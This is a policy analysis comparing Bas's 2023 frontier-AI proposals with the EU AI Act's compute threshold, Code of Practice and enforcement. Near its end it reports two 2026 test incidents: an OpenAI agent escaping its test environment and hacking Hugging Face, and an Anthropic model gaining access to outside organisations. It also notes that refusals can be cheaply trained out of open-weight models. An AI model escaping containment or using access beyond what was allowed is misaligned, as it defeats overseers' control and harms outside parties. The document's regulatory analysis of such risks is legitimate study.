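A compute threshold can still work as training becomes more efficient. Bas's range implies that by December 2026 a developer could match GPT-4 with between 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If people have learned to manage what GPT-4 can do, later models that match it with less compute may not need strict duties. Bas himself wanted models far behind the frontier to get less attention. A frontier model below the threshold is a much bigger problem.

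Bas co-wrote a paper on one way this could happen. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examines post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They include better prompts, access to tools, and programs that let a model work through a task in steps. The paper compares them by their "compute-equivalent gain". If a model with an enhancement performs as well as a model without it trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

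The authors worked from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. However, some enhancements need much more compute each time the model is used. When a model wrote 100 answers to a mathematics problem and a checking model picked the best, the gain was above 26, but answering each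 problem took about 200 times as much compute.

These gains are rough estimates, and the authors had little confidence in any single one. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does well, and a high gain may mean only that extra compute barely helps on a given test. Many enhancements also improve just one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with all kinds.

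Further training can greatly improve a model on some tasks while adding little to the compute that a threshold counts. Minerva is PaLM after further training on scientific papers, and in Bas's table the two differ by only 8% in compute. Yet a Minerva with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) beat a PaLM with 540 billion on two hard mathematics and science tests, which Davidson and colleagues counted as a gain of more than 67. On easier tests, the gain was about 5. Orca's developers fine-tuned their 13-billion-parameter model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests, although its training took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in all, less than even the 10^23 line that Bas had rejected as too low. This method cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model as a teacher, but it can pass abilities from a model above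 the line to one below it.

The paper concludes that rules on large training runs miss cheap enhancements, so regulators should also govern the enhancements and the way developers release models. An enhancement equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform on some tasks like an unenhanced model trained with 10^25. The paper recommends testing models with the best enhancements available and acting before the results reach a dangerous level, since later techniques may improve the models further. Bas had made a similar allowance for later improvements in his note when he argued for a cautious threshold.

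In December 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. The opening post of backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

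Kaplan's data also show how much the later stages of training matter. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Kaplan attributed the gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

This evidence weakens the case for a line at 10^26 much more than the case for Bas's figures, since a model can be below 10^26 and still far above 10^24. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thought the lower line might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

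The disclosure is a bigger problem for Bas's hopes for verification. The June 2023 report predicted that developers would be less reluctant to share their compute than other confidential details. In practice, the large companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. The public estimates that Bas wanted to use as a cross-check can therefore put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, and any public count of models above 10^25 has the same weakness. A regulator with access to a developer's logs could make a more accurate estimate.

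Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Bas shared this view and wanted other benchmarks alongside the threshold, within a broader set of rules. Compute suits this role because developers know the figure before release and regulators can use it without a mature science of testing. If the threshold catches a harmless model, it will be evaluated unnecessarily. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, perhaps nobody outside the company will examine it before release. Regulators therefore need a way to include models that are below the threshold but perform like those above it. Bas left room for this when he asked that the law allow other benchmarks, but his definition worked against it because it covered only models whose abilities came from resource-intensive training.

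## How the final Act compares, and how it has been applied

The adopted law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, avoids the main weakness of Bas's definition. Models usually enter its upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", because of the compute used to train them, but the Commission can also add models trained with less compute.

### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51, in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, starts from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes the compute for all work meant to make the model more capable before release, such as pre-training, producing synthetic data and fine-tuning. It excludes tools and better prompts added later.

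The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the duty often starts before training ends. A company that expects to pass the threshold six weeks into a run must notify the Commission before then.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

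The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to its questions and answers, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Bas had considered most of these too. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier.

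This second route could catch a frontier model that its developer trained very efficiently, but only if somebody notices the model first. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, though it has no comparable numerical threshold for judging this.

Bas wanted no figure in the law and suggested 10^24 as a starting point. Article 51 of the Act sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^25. The Commission can change it by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, and must do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had 10^25. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law, amended other parts of the Act. The European Commission's online edition marks those changes, and its *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Article 53* pages show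 none.

### Systemic risk and "severe risks to public safety"

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

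Bas defined frontier models by "severe risks to public safety". He also wrote of extreme, catastrophic and large-scale risks, but none of the six recommendations in his position paper contains the word "systemic". The Spanish presidency described its upper tier in terms of systemic risks the following month.

The Act's term, "systemic risk", is broader than Bas's. Its preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, all close to Bas's concerns, but also discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. The two are closer on what developers must do once a model is in the tier. Bas used a narrow test to select the models, but his clause on risk management covered fundamental rights, the environment and democracy as well as safety.

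Another difference is that the Act compares a model with the best ones available, whereas Bas's test was whether its capabilities were dangerous enough. Under the Act's definition, the leading models would have high-impact capabilities even if all of them were harmless. A dangerous model well behind the frontier would not have them, although the compute threshold might keep it in the tier. Bas's test fits the purpose of the law better, but a regulator can hardly apply it before somebody has tested the model. The Act's comparison does suit his wish that older models should get less attention over time.

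The breadth of the term caused a dispute in 2025, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, which spells out the duties in detail. A March draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Carme Artigas, who led the talks for the Spanish presidency, objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. They wrote that these were systemic risks providers had to assess, and that a code could not narrow a law the legislators had agreed on.

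The final Code is a compromise. It requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for systemic risks, but it names only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. That list is closer to Bas's idea of severe risks than the Act's own definition is.

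### The proposals beside the adopted text

| Subject | Bas's proposal, October 2023 | The adopted Act | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Stricter duties for frontier models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Close |
| Threshold | Figures outside the law, perhaps 10^24 FLOP at first | 10^25 FLOP in the law, open to change by delegated act (Article 51) | Partial |
| Independent evaluation | Independent experts must evaluate the model | Evaluation is compulsory, but the provider may do it (Article 55, recital 114) | Partial |
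| Risk management | Reduce risks to an acceptable level, with independent experts | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Fairly close |
| Incidents and corrective measures | Plans and staff ready to restrict or shut down a model | Track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (Article 55) | Partial |
| Logs and customer checks | Monitor logs and check who customers are | No explicit duty in Articles 53 or 55 | None |
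| Liability | Joint and several liability along the value chain | No such rule in Articles 53 or 55 | None |
| AI Office | Independent body with legal personality | Part of the Commission (Articles 3 and 64) | None on legal form |
| Open source | No exemption at the frontier, possible exemptions below it | No exemption for models with systemic risk, a partial one for others (Article 53) | Close |

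The Act also settles which duties smaller developers could drop, a question Bas had left open. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must document the model for the authorities, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The general duties Parliament proposed to test models and reduce their risks now apply only in the upper tier. Its proposed duties on data governance and quality management appear in neither Article 53 nor Article 55. The tier therefore relieves smaller developers, as Bas had said it would.

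Bas got half of what he asked for on evaluation. Article 55 obliges providers to evaluate their models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to document tests in which people attack the model, which resolves the concern in his journal paper that evaluation would remain only a suggestion. But the preamble allows "internal or independent external testing", so a provider may test its own product. Bas had changed Parliament's wording specifically to prevent this. The Act also doesn't require a provider to get approval from an evaluator or anyone else before putting a model on the market.

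Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify how far they must reduce them or who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bas's draft had much the same weakness.

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The June 2023 report by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had instead proposed making developers liable for leaked copies of their models. A direct security duty is easier to enforce before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't compensate people later harmed by a stolen model.

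The Act adopts little of Bas's plan for controlling a model after release. The preamble mentions monitoring after release as one way to manage risk, and a provider could use logs for this, but Articles 53 and 55 do not require it to keep logs or check its customers. On liability, Article 25 keeps the rule Bas had criticised, that a substantial modification of a high-risk system ends the original provider's legal role, although that company normally has to help the new provider. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a separate law from 2024, makes companies jointly and severally liable for damage from a defective product, including software, but an injured person still has to meet that law's conditions.

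Bas wanted a separate agency, but the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and all its references to the Office mean the Commission. The Commission arguably has more weight with foreign governments and developers than a separate agency would have had. But it also promotes Europe's AI industry and handles trade relations, which may conflict with strict supervision.

Open source is one of the areas where the final Act is closest to Bas's position. Providers that publish their model's weights, architecture and information on its use under a free licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The preamble states that early notification is especially important for open-source models, because measures may be harder to take once a model is public. Bas had given the same reason for testing such models before release.

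### Where the 10^25 figure came from

In early 2024 the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published its retrospective under its own name, without Bas as a signatory. The organisation welcomed the rules on evaluation, risk mitigation and incidents, and called the new AI Office "a unique agency in the world". It did not mention that the Office lacked the independence Bas had asked for, or that the proposals on liability and logs had failed.

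ORCG claimed to have contributed information to a "formula" that ties duties to criteria such as training compute. The claim is modest, since it concerns the method, not the threshold. The retrospective does not identify any official, meeting or clause that the information influenced. Its Spanish version lists three papers: Bas's position paper, his note on highly capable AI and the journal article. The first two suggested a threshold of 10^24. The list omits the June 2023 report, in which ORCG had used 10^25.

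The public record explains the choice of compute as a measure better than the choice of 10^25 floating-point operations as the threshold. Parliament's June 2023 draft already asked the AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run. The Spanish presidency's October plan and the American executive order also relied on compute. The Act's preamble calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", but gives no reason for the threshold.

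Public estimates in 2023 put only GPT-4 above that figure. Negotiators who wanted a very small tier could have chosen it without reading ORCG's work, so the match with the June 2023 report does not prove influence. ORCG quite plausibly helped make compute thresholds familiar in Madrid and Brussels, but so did many others.

### What the Code and the guidelines added

Article 55 fits on a page and leaves the details to the Code of Practice. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code or by other adequate means. The Code explains duties that are already legally binding, whereas France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of legal duties. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) called it the first major effort to turn broad safety principles into enforceable measures, and expected its success to depend on political will and institutions' capacity to enforce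 it.

The Code, published in July 2025, is closer to Bas's position on outside evaluation than the Act is. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test upper-tier models, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip this for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. They may also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The exception for failed searches is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the provider does the searching and has little reason to try hard.

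Signatories also have to define in advance what level of each systemic risk they would accept, and explain their criteria to the AI Office. The developer still makes the first judgment, but it can no longer choose the criteria after seeing the results. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and giving vetted users access before everyone else. Bas's customer checks and gradual release therefore remain as options for providers to use if they suit the risk.

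The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, cover companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company does not automatically take on all the duties of a provider. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, which here would be under 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

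The rule spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not meet. It also means that someone who cheaply trains the refusals out of an open-weight model almost never becomes a provider under the Act. The original developer remains responsible for foreseeing such changes and must address them before release. Bas also wanted that developer to help test modified versions, but the guidelines add no such duty.

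### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of the most advanced models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. It can now request information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step, with these powers held in reserve. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code.

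Article 92 restores some of the independence that Article 55 lacks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. These experts work for the regulator, so they avoid the conflict of interest that an auditor paid by the developer would have. But the Commission may use them only in those cases, whereas Bas wanted outsiders to examine every frontier model.

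Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Act its first serious test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the Office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Bas had wanted the Act to be stricter on the last two.

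On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market. The exclusion remains in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act marked up with the omnibus's changes. Some lawyers therefore conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

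The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use, and under the preamble providers should take measures throughout the model's lifecycle. A company would find it hard to invoke the exemption for tests of a model already on the market. For a new, unreleased model, the companies have the better argument, because the exemption is explicit and the references to development can be read as applying only once the model is for sale.

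Incident reporting raises a similar problem. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. A hack of a company may fit none of these categories. Under the Code, which is broader, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

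Bas's proposals might not have prevented the dispute. His clause on risk management covered testing as well as release, but none of his six recommendations changed the exemption for research, and he thought regulators would struggle to enforce evaluations during training.
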